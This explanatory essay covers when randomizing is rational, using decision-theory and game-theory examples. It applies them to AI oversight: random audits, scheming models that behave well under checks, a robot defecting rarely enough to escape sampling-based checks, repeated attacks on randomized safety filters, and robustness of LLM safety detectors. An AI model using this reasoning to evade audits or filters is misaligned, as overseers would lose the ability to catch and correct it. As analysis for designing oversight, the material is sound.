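# When AI systems and their overseers should randomize on purpose

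## Why a rational agent usually has no reason to randomize

To randomize is to let a chance event, such as a coin toss or the output of a random number generator, determine what one does. People randomize in games, in medical trials and when they allocate something that only one of them can have. An AI system can also choose its next move at random, and its overseers can choose at random which pieces of its work to check. The standard result in decision theory is that an agent with settled goals and beliefs never gains by randomizing. Several of the assumptions behind this result fail in situations that matter for AI safety.

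*Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) begins with an example from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. A driver comes to a stop sign at an empty intersection. Driving through without stopping would save time, fuel and brake wear, but there is a small chance that a patrol officer is watching and will issue a fine. Godfrey-Smith thought it would never make sense for the driver to decide by tossing a coin, even though the idea may seem natural.

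A *policy* is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation it can meet. A *deterministic policy* always gives the same action in the same situation. A *randomized policy*, which game theorists call a mixed strategy, assigns a probability to each action, and the action is then drawn at random according to those probabilities. The *expected utility* of a policy is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

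The agent may be an AI system or its *overseer*, the person, organization or program that checks the system and decides what happens next. An *aligned* system pursues what its developers and users intend. A *scheming model* is a misaligned model that behaves well when it expects a check so that it can pursue its own aims later.

### Why a coin cannot beat the best option

Icard puts numbers on the stop sign. There is an officer at one sign in ten, a ticket costs 20 units, and a single stop costs 1.1. Stopping therefore has a utility of −1.1. Driving through has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−20) = −2, so the driver should stop. Now suppose the driver uses a biased coin and drives through with probability q. The expected utility is

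(1 − q) × (−1.1) + q × (−2) = −1.1 − 0.9q.

This is a straight line that falls as q rises, so the best value of q is zero. A fair coin gives −1.55, halfway between the two pure options.

The same holds for any two actions A and B with expected utilities U(A) and U(B). Choosing A with probability q is worth qU(A) + (1 − q)U(B), a weighted average that cannot exceed the larger of U(A) and U(B). This is also true with more than two actions. Icard makes the more general point that randomizing cannot be strictly better when the value function is convex, meaning that the value of a mixture is at most the matching average of the values of the actions in it. Expected utility is linear, so it is a special case. To show that randomizing is strictly better, one must therefore find a value function that is not convex.

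The same calculation applies to an overseer. Suppose it has time to check only one of two outputs, and the first has a 5% chance of containing a defect while the second has a 2% chance. Always checking the first finds a defect in 5% of cases, while choosing by a fair coin toss finds one in 3.5%. Randomizing therefore finds fewer defects for the same effort, as long as whoever produces the outputs doesn't react to how the overseer chooses.

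The proof leaves room for randomizing only when options tie. If the chance of an officer were 5.5%, both options at the stop sign would have an expected cost of 1.1, and so would any coin toss between them. The driver could toss a coin but would have no need to. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, adds that allowing coin tosses doesn't narrow the choice, because it adds infinitely many equally good biased coins to the original two actions. A fixed rule can break the tie just as well. *Friend or Foe* (2025), which models a designer who delegates to an AI of unknown alignment, contains a proof that for any worst-case and best-case payoffs the designer can reach by breaking ties at random, some fixed tie-breaking rule matches or improves on both.

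### Where the proof stops working

The calculation at the stop sign depended on several assumptions. The chance of meeting an officer stayed at 10% whatever policy the driver adopted, and the driver had a single figure for that chance. Only the outcomes mattered, and they could all be measured on one scale. The driver made one decision and could not mistake it for another.

When the state of the world depends on the agent's policy, expected payoff may no longer be a linear function of the policy's probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who learns your probabilities before moving, but not your draw, any fixed move is certain to lose, while choosing each move with probability one third breaks even on average. Randomizing is best in this game because changing the probabilities also changes what the opponent does. Icard sets such cases aside because he thinks they so clearly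 favor randomizing.

An agent that can't settle on one probability for each possible state of the world may judge each policy by its worst case. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) gives an example. A firm must bet on one of two technologies and has no idea which is right. The right bet pays 5 and the wrong one pays 3, so either bet guarantees only 3. If the firm bets on the first technology with probability q, its expected payoff is 3 + 2q when that technology is right and 5 − 2q when it is wrong. The smaller of these is largest at q = 1/2, so choosing by a fair coin guarantees an expected payoff of 4 whichever technology is right.

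A Bayesian, who puts a probability on every uncertain claim, would say the firm should estimate how likely each technology is to be right. If it gives the first technology a 60% chance, betting on it is worth 4.2, which beats the coin. At exactly 50%, either bet is worth 4, the same as the coin. This reply depends on the firm having grounds for such an estimate. *The Power of Noise*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a practical reason to do without one. Software that works only when its inputs follow a certain probability distribution is hard to check and reuse, so engineers often want a guarantee that covers every input. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the essay quotes, objects that planning for the worst case makes little sense where nothing in the environment is hostile.

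Zollman raises a different worry about worst-case rules. Once the coin has landed, the firm holds one definite bet with a guarantee of 3, so by its own standard it is worse off than before the toss. It would rather not have looked, or would like to toss again. A Bayesian who tosses a coin to break a tie doesn't have this problem, because both results were equally good from the start. Zollman concludes that any theory under which an agent strictly prefers a lottery to each of the options in it must explain why the agent should go along with the result. This matters for a committee that can reopen its decision, though it may not matter much for a machine that executes the draw at once.

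The lottery can also have value of its own, or the goal can depend on the spread of outcomes as well as their average. In *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak lets agents overweight or underweight probabilities according to their attitude to risk. Zollman gives an example of such an agent, who replaces each probability by its square root. One action yields −10 with probability 0.1 and 2 otherwise, and the other yields 10 with probability 0.1 and −2 otherwise. Alone, the actions score about 1.4 and 1.8, while a mixture that picks the first about 52% of the time scores 2.4.

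*Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a more mechanical example, in which the goal is to limit an outside observer's peak uncertainty about a system's state, measured as entropy. Two actions each scatter the system over five states, one action a step later than the other. Either action alone produces a peak entropy of ln 5, about 1.61. Choosing between them with a fair coin spreads the scattering over two steps and lowers the peak to about 1.50. But the coin has to be close to fair. An 80/20 coin raises the peak to 1.79, which is worse than not randomizing.

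An agent sometimes cannot rank its options. Zollman's traveler, choosing between two flights, cannot say how much his career should count against a morning with his family. If each flight scores 1 on one value and 0 on the other, a fair coin has an expected score of 0.5 under every weighting, so a rule that picks the option with the best worst case will favor it. A parent who can attend only one child's event may instead toss a coin to be fair.

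### The absent-minded driver

The least disputed case for randomizing involves memory loss. In the standard example, from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), a man sits in a bar late at night, planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he ends up at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. Game theorists say an agent has *imperfect recall* when it cannot tell which of several identical-looking decisions it faces, or whether it has faced them before.

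A deterministic policy must give the same action at both exits. "Always exit" leads to the disastrous area and "always continue" leads to the motel, so no deterministic policy ever gets him home. Let him instead continue with probability p, with a fresh draw at each exit. He takes the first exit with probability 1 − p, gets home with probability p(1 − p), and reaches the motel with probability p². The expected utility is

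0 × (1 − p) + 4p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. Continuing with probability 2/3 is worth 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3, compared with 1 for the best deterministic policy.

| Policy | Value at the outset |
|---|---|
| Always exit | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin once in the bar, then always exit or always continue | 0.5 |
| Always continue | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin at each exit | 1.25 |
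| Continue with probability 2/3 at each exit | 1.33 |

Whether a coin toss can help depends on when the driver makes it. A single toss in the bar only picks one of the two deterministic policies, so the averaging argument still applies. Separate tosses at the exits can produce the sequence "continue, then exit", which no deterministic policy can produce.

Piccione and Rubinstein, following earlier work by John Isbell, prove that memory loss can make randomizing strictly better for a single agent that maximizes expected utility only if the agent can meet the same-looking situation twice on one path. Otherwise, each probability it chooses enters the formula only to the first power, so the formula is linear in that probability and some fixed action does at least as well. The driver may meet the same situation twice, which is where the p² comes from. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde,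 Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case, in which choosing a policy means maximizing a polynomial in the action probabilities, and finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance quickly.

How much the driver gains by randomizing depends on the payoffs. In Zollman's version, home is worth 3, and the best policy is to continue with probability 3/4, which gives an expected value of 9/8. If home is worth no more than twice as much as the motel, the driver should always continue.

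The example became famous for a puzzle that arises once the driver is on the road. A driver who follows the 2/3 policy reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so at any exit he should assign a probability of 0.6 to being at the first. If he uses that belief to recompute the best policy for the rest of the trip, he finds that he should continue with probability 1/3. He now wants to change his plan, even though he has learned nothing he did not expect to learn. The only policy he would not want to change in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth just 1.19 when evaluated from the bar.

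Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no inconsistency, because a driver at an exit controls only what he does there and must take his behavior at the other exit as given. With the 2/3 policy in force, exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and so is continuing, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their 1997 survey of the replies, Piccione and Rubinstein note that most arrive at exiting with probability 1/3, but by different reasoning. They doubt that any one line of reasoning is the correct one, though their original paper treats sticking to the best advance plan as obviously the right norm. The dispute matters less for an AI system whose developers fix its policy before deployment, because they are in the position of the driver planning at the bar before he sets out.

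AI systems can be in the driver's position by design. Tewolde and colleagues mention agents that must not know whether they have been tested before, and systems that must delete private information. Piccione and Rubinstein also interpret the "driver" as an organization whose members share one goal and follow the same simple instructions at different times. Many copies of one model working on a task without a shared record would fit that description.

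### Saving thought and saving memory

Icard argues that there are only two sound reasons to randomize when the choice has no causal effect on the state of the world. One is that thinking takes time. An agent that has no more time to deliberate should randomize if that is the best option it has found. A football player taking a penalty kick cannot work out in a fraction of a second which way the goalkeeper will dive, but a random choice gives him an even chance of picking the open side.

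The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave the Bayesian reply that for every randomized method, there is a deterministic one that gets better results from the same data but takes more thought. Icard illustrates this with a medical trial of four people. The experimenter is certain that only one trait could affect the outcome and that two of the four have it, so she should put one of those two in each group. A random split into pairs would put both in the same group one time in three. *The Power of Noise* answers that people often run experiments because they know little about the subject, so nobody can list every trait that might matter. Icard agrees with Jaynes that more reflection might well lead to a deterministic choice, but he denies that this helps someone who has to act now.

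His other reason is limited memory, which applies even to an agent that can think without using time or resources. Suppose the stop sign example has 35 signs in a row, and the loss from stopping compounds, so that K stops add a total of 1.1^K to the driver's loss. A driver who can count does best by stopping at 32 signs and driving through 3, for an expected loss of about 27.1. Without randomizing, a driver with no memory of earlier signs can either always stop, for a loss of 28.1, or never stop, for an expected loss of about 71. Driving through each sign with probability 0.1 lowers the expected loss to 27.4, which removes about two thirds of the extra loss caused by having no memory.

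Randomizing helps more in a guessing task. An agent watches a long run of tosses of a coin that lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, and must keep guessing which. It has only two memory states, one for each guess. The best deterministic rule starts with the 99% guess and switches for good at the first tails. This is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses but hardly better than chance after 500, because either coin eventually lands tails. If the agent instead returns to the 99% guess with a probability of about 3% whenever it sees heads, it is right at least 77% of the time for any run longer than a few dozen tosses.

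The averaging proof does not apply here. A randomized machine can always be described as a lottery over deterministic machines, but in this case those deterministic machines need more than two memory states. A perfect Bayesian who had to build a two-state guesser would build the randomized one. The Bayesian can still recommend adding memory, which is good advice where memory is easy to add. Pigeons seem to rely on memory where they can. In experiments that rewarded them for varied sequences of key presses, they learned short fixed patterns when these were enough, and pecked more or less at random when the ideal pattern grew to eight presses. Today's AI systems can store far more than a pigeon, so this reason to randomize applies to them mainly where someone withholds memory on purpose or where copies of a system cannot communicate.

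### Chance, noise and unpredictability

Zollman says an agent randomizes only if it prefers to be less certain of its own action than it could be. Someone who has not yet thought about tomorrow's lunch is uncertain what she will order, but she has not chosen to randomize. The distinction matters for language models because they commonly produce text by drawing each next word or word fragment from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same request can differ. That variation is *sampling noise* unless someone has set the probabilities of the actions to serve a purpose. If a quirk in training makes a model inspect one file 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its choice is random in the statistical sense but has none of the benefits of well-chosen probabilities.

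An agent that wants to keep another party guessing does not always need real chance, because it only has to be unpredictable to that party. Zollman takes an example from Richard Bellman and David Blackwell's 1949 analysis of simplified poker. One player has a hidden number between 0 and 1 and may bet. The other player's number, say 0.5, is face up. When the first player has a losing number, they should bluff half the time. They can do this by tossing a coin or by bluffing whenever their number is below 0.25. The second method is deterministic, but the opponent gains nothing from knowing the rule because they cannot see the number.

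Conversely, a draw that passes every statistical test can be useless against an observer who can reproduce it. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes an agent that may pay $1 to open one of two boxes. A predictor has already run a copy of the agent and put $3 in the box the copy did not choose. If the agent and its copy flip independent fair coins, the agent finds the money half the time and earns 50 cents on average. If their draws match, as they would for two programs that start their random number generators from the same seed, the agent always opens the empty box and would do better to open neither.

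## Behavior that an opponent cannot exploit

A defender can guard only one of two assets, one worth 4 and the other worth 1. An attacker chooses one to attack. He wins its full value if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. The defender loses whatever the attacker wins, so this is a *zero-sum game*.

The best fixed choice is to guard the asset worth 4. An attacker who knows this takes the cheaper asset, and the defender loses 1. Suppose the defender guards the valuable asset with probability p instead. Attacking it then wins 4(1 − p) on average, and attacking the cheaper one wins p. The attacker picks the larger of these amounts, and the defender wants the larger one to be as small as possible. One falls as p rises and the other grows, so the best point is where they are equal:

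4(1 − p) = p, so p = 0.8.

Either attack now wins 0.8 on average, compared with the loss of 1 under the best fixed choice.

The attacker can do the same calculation. If he attacks the valuable asset with probability q, he wins 1 − q on average when the guard is there and 4q when the guard is at the less valuable one. At q = 0.2 both equal 0.8, so he averages 0.8 whatever the defender does. Neither side can therefore do better than 0.8 on average against an opponent who plays well. In 1928, John von Neumann proved the *minimax theorem*, that every zero-sum game between two players with finitely many actions has such a number, called the *value* of the game, as long as both players may randomize. With fixed choices only, this game would have no such number, because the defender could guarantee nothing better than a loss of 1 and the attacker could not guarantee any win.

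The two policies form an *equilibrium*, a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Each side's probabilities have to leave the other side with no clear best move, so they depend on the other side's payoffs. This is why the attacker goes for the valuable asset only one time in five. Suppose that asset were worth 9 to the defender but still 4 to the attacker. In equilibrium, the guard would still stand there 80% of the time, because the attacker's payoffs haven't changed, but the attacker would go for it only 10% of the time.

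The *exploitability* of a policy is how much more than the equilibrium payoff the best-informed opponent can win against it. In the original game it looks like this:

| Probability of guarding the asset worth 4 | Attacker's best target | Expected loss | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Asset worth 4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | Asset worth 4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | Asset worth 4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | Either | 0.8 | 0 |
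| 0.9 | Asset worth 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | Asset worth 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

Choosing by a fair coin loses the defender twice as much on average as always guarding the valuable asset. Randomizing beats the best fixed choice only if the probability of guarding the valuable asset is between 0.75 and 1. A defender who cannot produce roughly the right probabilities may therefore do better by always guarding that asset. Whether language models can produce them is a separate question.

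A strategy that cannot be exploited also gives up gains against weak opponents. The 80/20 guard loses 0.8 on average even to an attacker who always goes for the valuable asset. A guard who noticed that habit could stop him every time.

### What the opponent gets to see

The defender can publish the 80/20 policy without increasing the expected loss, because the policy was calculated on the assumption that the attacker knows it. But an attacker who can also see where the guard is standing tonight wins 1 four times in five and 4 the rest of the time, for an average of 1.6. Against that attacker, the defender should stop randomizing and always guard the valuable asset, which limits the loss to 1.

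An opponent who sees only past actions can estimate the policy, but if the draws are independent, he can learn nothing more from them. A rota that sends the guard to the less valuable asset every fifth night has the same frequencies, but it works only until someone spots the pattern. After that, the defender loses 1.6 a night, the same as if the attacker saw the draw. People tend to produce patterns like this. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) mentions an online rock-paper-scissors program that predicts people's moves from their earlier ones. After about 2.2 million rounds, it had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost.

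The same choice comes up with classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as "grant the loan" and "refuse". Applicants who know how a lender's classifier works can change how they present themselves to get through. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, let the lender publish a probability distribution over several classifiers and draw a new one for each applicant. The best distribution always does at least as well as the best single classifier, because the lender can put all the probability on that one.

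Randomizing between classifiers does strictly better than using a single one when it makes gaming not worthwhile. In Geary and Gouk's model, turning a refusal into an acceptance is worth 2 units of effort to an applicant, so fooling just one of two equally likely classifiers is worth only 1. An applicant who needs 1.5 units of effort to fool either classifier, and more than 2 to fool both, would game a single published classifier but not the mixture. In one artificial dataset, mixing two classifiers lowered the error rate from 0.43 to 0.34. On three tabular datasets, an even mixture of two decision trees beat the best single tree only when gaming took neither very little nor very much effort, and adding more trees helped little.

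The lender could also use one fixed classifier and keep it secret. Geary and Gouk found that secrecy can work better than randomizing when each applicant acts alone, but loses this advantage once applicants pool a few observations. Pooling doesn't hurt the randomized policy, because the lender has already published everything applicants could learn by pooling.

### Opponents who can run a copy

Someone with an AI system's code, or a copy of the system, can run it in advance to see what it will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which Alice can pay a fixed cost to simulate a robot that Bob sends to deal with her. She learns exactly what the robot will do in *pure-strategy simulation*, but only the probabilities of its possible actions in *mixed-strategy simulation*.

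In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move with equal probability protects the robot if Alice learns only the probabilities, but she wins every round if she can predict the draw. Choosing at random among three robots that each always play a different move would not protect Bob, because Alice could learn the move by simulating the robot he sent. The robot itself has to draw its move at random after Alice has simulated it, using a source of randomness that her copy does not share.

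Kovařík and colleagues focus mainly on games where both sides could gain from trust. In one example, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend $100,000 for an investment that will earn $40,000. If she trusts the robot and it cooperates, she and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, she loses $100,000 and Bob gains $100,000. If she walks out, both get nothing. Bob always does at least as well when the robot defects as when it cooperates, so without simulation Alice walks out.

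Now suppose Alice can pay 2 to learn exactly what the robot will do. If she always checked, Bob would always send an honest robot, so she would have no reason to check. Both of them randomize in the equilibrium that improves on walking out. With these payoffs, Bob sends a defecting robot 2% of the time, and Alice checks 80% of the time and otherwise trusts blindly. She earns 17.6 on average and he earns 20. Similar reasoning supports random audits of AI systems.

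The arrangement fails if simulation reveals only probabilities. Bob can replace the honest robot with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice will still trust it after checking. He can keep lowering the rate until it reaches 100/120, or about 83%, where her expected gain from trusting the robot is zero. At that rate she would not recover the 2 she pays to simulate it, so she doesn't simulate, and the only remaining equilibrium is for her to walk out. Bob would therefore have been better off with a robot that could not randomize in secret.

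Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this. In any game where the robot sees Alice's move before acting and never picks a response when another would be better for both players, learning the robot's probabilities cannot create an equilibrium that is better for both.

A safer option between full trust and walking out can help Alice. Suppose she can trust the robot partially, gaining 10 if it cooperates and losing 25 if it defects, and the robot cannot tell which kind of trust she has chosen. Bob now has to keep the cooperation rate at about 88%, because below that Alice would switch to partial trust and he would earn less. At that rate, full trust is worth almost 6 to her, which is more than the cost of looking.

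In other games, trust depends on unpredictability. If Bob has to keep his profits in a password-protected account and Alice could predict the outcomes of his random choices, she would learn the password and take everything, so he would refuse to deal with her. A randomly generated password protects him if she can see only the probabilities of his choices. In general, it is NP-hard to decide whether mixed-strategy simulation, which reveals only those probabilities, adds an equilibrium that both players prefer.

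The model leaves out repeated dealings, private information, and simulation based on a limited number of samples. The last is probably closest to how someone would check a language model today, by running it many times on the same request. A hundred runs would almost certainly expose a language model that defects 17% of the time, but would have about a 90% chance of missing one that defects 0.1% of the time.

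### Paying for a coin

Philosophers have debated a more extreme case, in which the opponent has predicted your choice before you make it. In Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014), Death has predicted whether you will be in Aleppo or Damascus tomorrow and will wait for you there. If you meet him, you die, and his predictions of people's choices are almost always right. For a small fee, a merchant offers to decide for you by tossing a coin, and Death can't predict how it will land. Buying the toss raises your chance of survival from nearly zero to one half.

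The dispute is about whether *causal decision theory* allows you to pay to toss the coin. Under this theory, an agent weighs only what its action could cause. Under its main rival, *evidential decision theory*, the agent also counts what the action would be evidence for. Suppose survival is worth 10, the fee is d, and you assign probability P to Death being in Damascus. Death has already chosen his city, so your choice can't move him. Under causal decision theory, going to Aleppo is therefore worth 10P, staying in Damascus is worth 10(1 − P), and tossing the coin is worth 5 − d. One of the two cities is always worth at least 5, so the coin is never the best option, however small the fee. Under evidential decision theory, either city is worth close to 0, because choosing it is strong evidence that Death is there too, and the coin is worth much more. Ahmed concluded that causal decision theory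 is false.

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, agree that you should buy the coin, but they reject evidential decision theory for other reasons. They propose *functional decision theory*, in which you ask what would happen if your decision procedure gave a different output. Death predicts you by running something close to that procedure, so if it sent you to Aleppo, he would be in Aleppo. If you let the coin decide, he can no longer predict where you will go this way. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares object that causal reasoning has you treat Death as able to predict everything about you except your final decision. Soares and Levinstein admit that functional decision theory needs an account of what would be true if a mathematical function returned something other than what it does return, and nobody has a full one.

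Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the calculation stops too early. As you lean toward Damascus, you come to expect Death there, so Aleppo starts to look better. Leaning toward Aleppo has the opposite effect. Deliberation settles only when you are evenly undecided, and then something has to break the tie. If Death can't foresee how the tie will break either, you survive half the time without paying the fee. Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, asks why anyone would pay for randomness they can have for free.

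Schwarz (2017), in the blog post *Dicing with death*, works out how each theory does depending on what Death can predict:

| What Death can predict | Average payoff, causal | Average payoff, evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's argument works only if Death can predict the tie-break but not the coin. Schwarz argues that causal decision theory does not recommend indecision in this case, because an undecided person is sure to die and any definite choice looks better. But each definite choice also looks wrong as soon as you settle on it, so the theory has no stable recommendation, which he finds a little awkward. If you rank the unstable options anyway, by the measure in his model of deliberation, buying the coin ranks highest.

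Lu doubts that the case is coherent. If Death predicts you by simulating your reasoning, his simulation reaches the same even split that you do, so he learns nothing about how you will break the tie. That is a fair point about a person with some hidden source of chance, but it is weaker for software. As Oesterheld and Conitzer note, anyone who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly, including how it breaks ties.

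Lu also compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots. In the first, the goalkeeper reads your body as you kick, so a gadget that picks your direction at random at the last moment clearly helps. In the second, he chooses which way to dive when you walk onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget is pointless in the second case because the goalkeeper's choice is already fixed, and that Ahmed's readers confuse the two cases. But anyone who believes the goalkeeper saves 99% of shots with his eyes closed should also expect to score far more often with the gadget. The example therefore seems to restate the disagreement more than settle it. Lu does accept that causal decision theorists would fare badly against Death if they could not randomize for free.

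People can make money from an agent that reasons this way. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Adversarial Offer*, a version of the earlier game, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each. She has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Any box he buys therefore has only a 25% chance of holding money, and he loses 25 cents on average. But by the causal calculation, at least one of the boxes has at least a 50% chance of being full, so it looks worth at least $1.50 and he buys it. If the seller were right only 51% of the time, she could still profit by putting $2.02 in a box instead of $3. If she also offers, the day before, to cancel the sale for 20 cents, a causal decision theorist who foresees his own purchase will pay, although he could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

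An unpredictable coin would help this buyer, as it helped the copied agent in the earlier game, but causal decision theory never makes him strictly prefer to use it. The seller may also be able to predict that he will toss the coin, even if she can't predict how it will land, and leave both boxes empty. Or she could watch for the toss and then take the money out. If the seller punishes randomizing, the safe policy is to buy nothing.

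### When the opponent can try again

Flipping a coin for an even chance of escaping Death is valuable if he comes only once. If he came back every day, the coin would give one extra day on average. The guard in the two-asset game has the same problem if the attacker can return every night without penalty. An attacker who goes for the valuable asset each time succeeds with probability 0.2 a night and has an 89% chance of getting it within ten nights, whereas a guard who always stayed at that asset would never lose it.

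Suppose a filter on an AI system's inputs lets a harmful request through 1% of the time, at random. The chance that at least one of 100 independent tries gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 500 tries it is over 99%. A deterministic filter that misses 1% of harmful requests treats a given request the same way every time, so an attacker whose request is blocked has to find a different one that works.

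Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on the penalty for failure. With a 1% chance of success, an attempt is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 99 times the loss from a failure. Operators can also limit the number of attempts. If each failure has a 10% chance of leading to permanent exclusion, an attacker who keeps trying has about a 9% chance of ever succeeding. If every failure leads to exclusion, that chance falls to 1%. Exclusion matters little to an anonymous user who can open new accounts, but it would matter a great deal to a scheming model whose overseers would shut it down after one caught attempt.

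### Randomized defenses of classifiers

Researchers have tested these ideas most thoroughly on image classifiers, which make mistakes when someone makes small, carefully chosen changes to an image. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) used game theory to show that the game between classifier and attacker has no equilibrium if both are deterministic, and that for any deterministic classifier, some randomized classifier performs better. Under a strong attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, their randomized classifier was 55% accurate, compared with 42% for adversarial training, which trains a classifier on altered images.

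*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that defenders should avoid randomness where they can. An attacker who needs only one success can keep resubmitting the same image until the classifier gets it wrong. The paper calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If a randomized classifier labels an image correctly with probability p, it labels it correctly N times in a row with probability pᴺ. A deterministic version that fixes the random draw once is just as accurate on the first try, and resubmitting the same image doesn't lower its accuracy.

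These two results are compatible. Pinot and colleagues measured average accuracy against an attacker who knows the randomized policy but not the draw, as in the two-asset game. Lucas and colleagues counted an image as lost if any of many attempts succeeded.

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether existing defenses worked because of their randomness. They took three published defenses and attacked each in two versions, the original and one with the random noise fixed. One defense, *randomized smoothing*, adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. With about five or more copies, smoothing with fixed noise resisted the attack just as well as smoothing with fresh noise. A defense that cleans up images with a specially trained model also did about equally well with either kind of noise.

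Variation did help the remaining defense, which uses an image-generating diffusion model to remove noise, at least against the attack used. The defense kept an accuracy of 88% with fresh random noise and 67% with fixed noise. Alternating between two noise patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and a fixed cycle of three worked as well as fresh random noise.

Smoothing still has an important advantage in that its robustness can be proved. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) defines the smoothed classifier's answer as the class y that maximizes the probability that f(x + η) = y, where f is the original classifier, x the input and η normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Adding noise to two nearby inputs produces largely overlapping distributions, so the class probabilities can't differ much between them. If the winning class has a probability p above one half, no change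 to the input shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, that length is about 1.16.

This guarantee does not depend on unpredictability, because the probabilities in the formula are fixed for each input and the random draws are just a practical way to estimate them. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) contains a similar theorem for randomized classifiers more generally. A designer can draw a set of random numbers in advance, use the same set for every input, run the classifier with each number and take a majority vote. The resulting classifier is deterministic, and with enough draws its performance under attack is closely related to that of the randomized original. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of changes the attacker can make. The paper recommends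 this method for critical decisions, where the same input should always get the same label.

The guarantees for language models are small so far. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied smoothing to safety detectors, which judge whether a request is harmful. They could certify a detector built on GPT-4o against changes to about two tokens (words or word fragments) on average. They could certify a detector built on the smaller Llama-3-8B against changes to about six, but in an easier setting where the attacker could change only the end of the request.

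Measured results look much better than this, but Chen and colleagues give a reason to distrust them. Their strongest attack, which had full access to the models and could add 20 tokens, cut the scores of nearly all the deterministic defenses they tested to about 0%, while the randomized defenses still scored between 62% and 88%. Because 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means, the true scores of the randomized defenses should be low too. Randomness had mostly made it hard for the attack to search for weak points, which a better attack could probably still find.

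Researchers who propose randomized defenses now expect this objection. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) introduces a randomized image classifier and tests it in several ways, including with attacks that average over its random choices and attacks built on a different model. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy is about 87% on unaltered images. Under the main attack, accuracy fell from 79.8% after 10 steps to 76.1% after 100. The steady decline is a good sign because it suggests that noise was not simply blocking the attack. However, these results cover only known attacks and, unlike a certificate, do not guarantee a minimum accuracy against better ones.

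### Why a firm refusal can beat a mixture

The guard randomizes because an attacker who could predict him would know where to strike. But being predictable can help the target of a threat. Someone who threatens harm to get money needs the target to pay at least some of the time. If the target is certain to refuse, the threatener does best to do nothing, which is also what the target wants.

Suppose a threatener spends 50 to make a threat and demands 1,000. If the target pays with probability q, the threatener expects to gain 1,000q − 50, which is positive when q is above 5%. A target who pays 10% of the time will therefore attract threats, and each will cost it 100 on average in payments, plus any harm that follows when it refuses. A target who never pays attracts no threats from anyone who knows this and only wants money. Paying 3% of the time would also deter this threatener, but the target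 would gain nothing and would attract anyone who can make the same threat for less than 30.

But once someone has made a threat, giving in may be better than suffering the harm. Refusing therefore requires *commitment*, which means binding oneself to a policy in advance, in a way that others can rely on. This may be easier for an AI system whose code others can inspect than for a person. Inspectable code would also have helped Bob, whose robot lost Alice's business because she could not rule out a secret chance of defection.

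Soares and Levinstein describe a related case called XOR Blackmail. You have heard a rumor that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows the truth sends you a letter asking for $1,000. In it, she explains that she sends it only if either there are no termites and you will pay, or there are termites and you won't. An evidential decision theorist pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. But paying doesn't change whether the house has termites. People who would pay get the letter only when their house is fine, so they lose $1,000 for no benefit, while people who would refuse get it only when they have termites, which they would have had anyway. The sender cannot cause the damage, so this isn't quite a threat, but it shows how a known willingness to pay can lead someone to demand payment.

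Firm refusal works less well against people who don't respond to incentives or don't believe the policy. Suppose 2% of the people who could threaten a target would carry out a harm of 20,000 against anyone who refuses, whatever they know about the target's policy. A target who always refuses then loses an average of 400 per potential threatener. A target who always pays loses 1,000 per potential threatener, because all of them will make the threat. If the share were above 5%, a target would lose less by always paying.

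## Whether language models can randomize when they should

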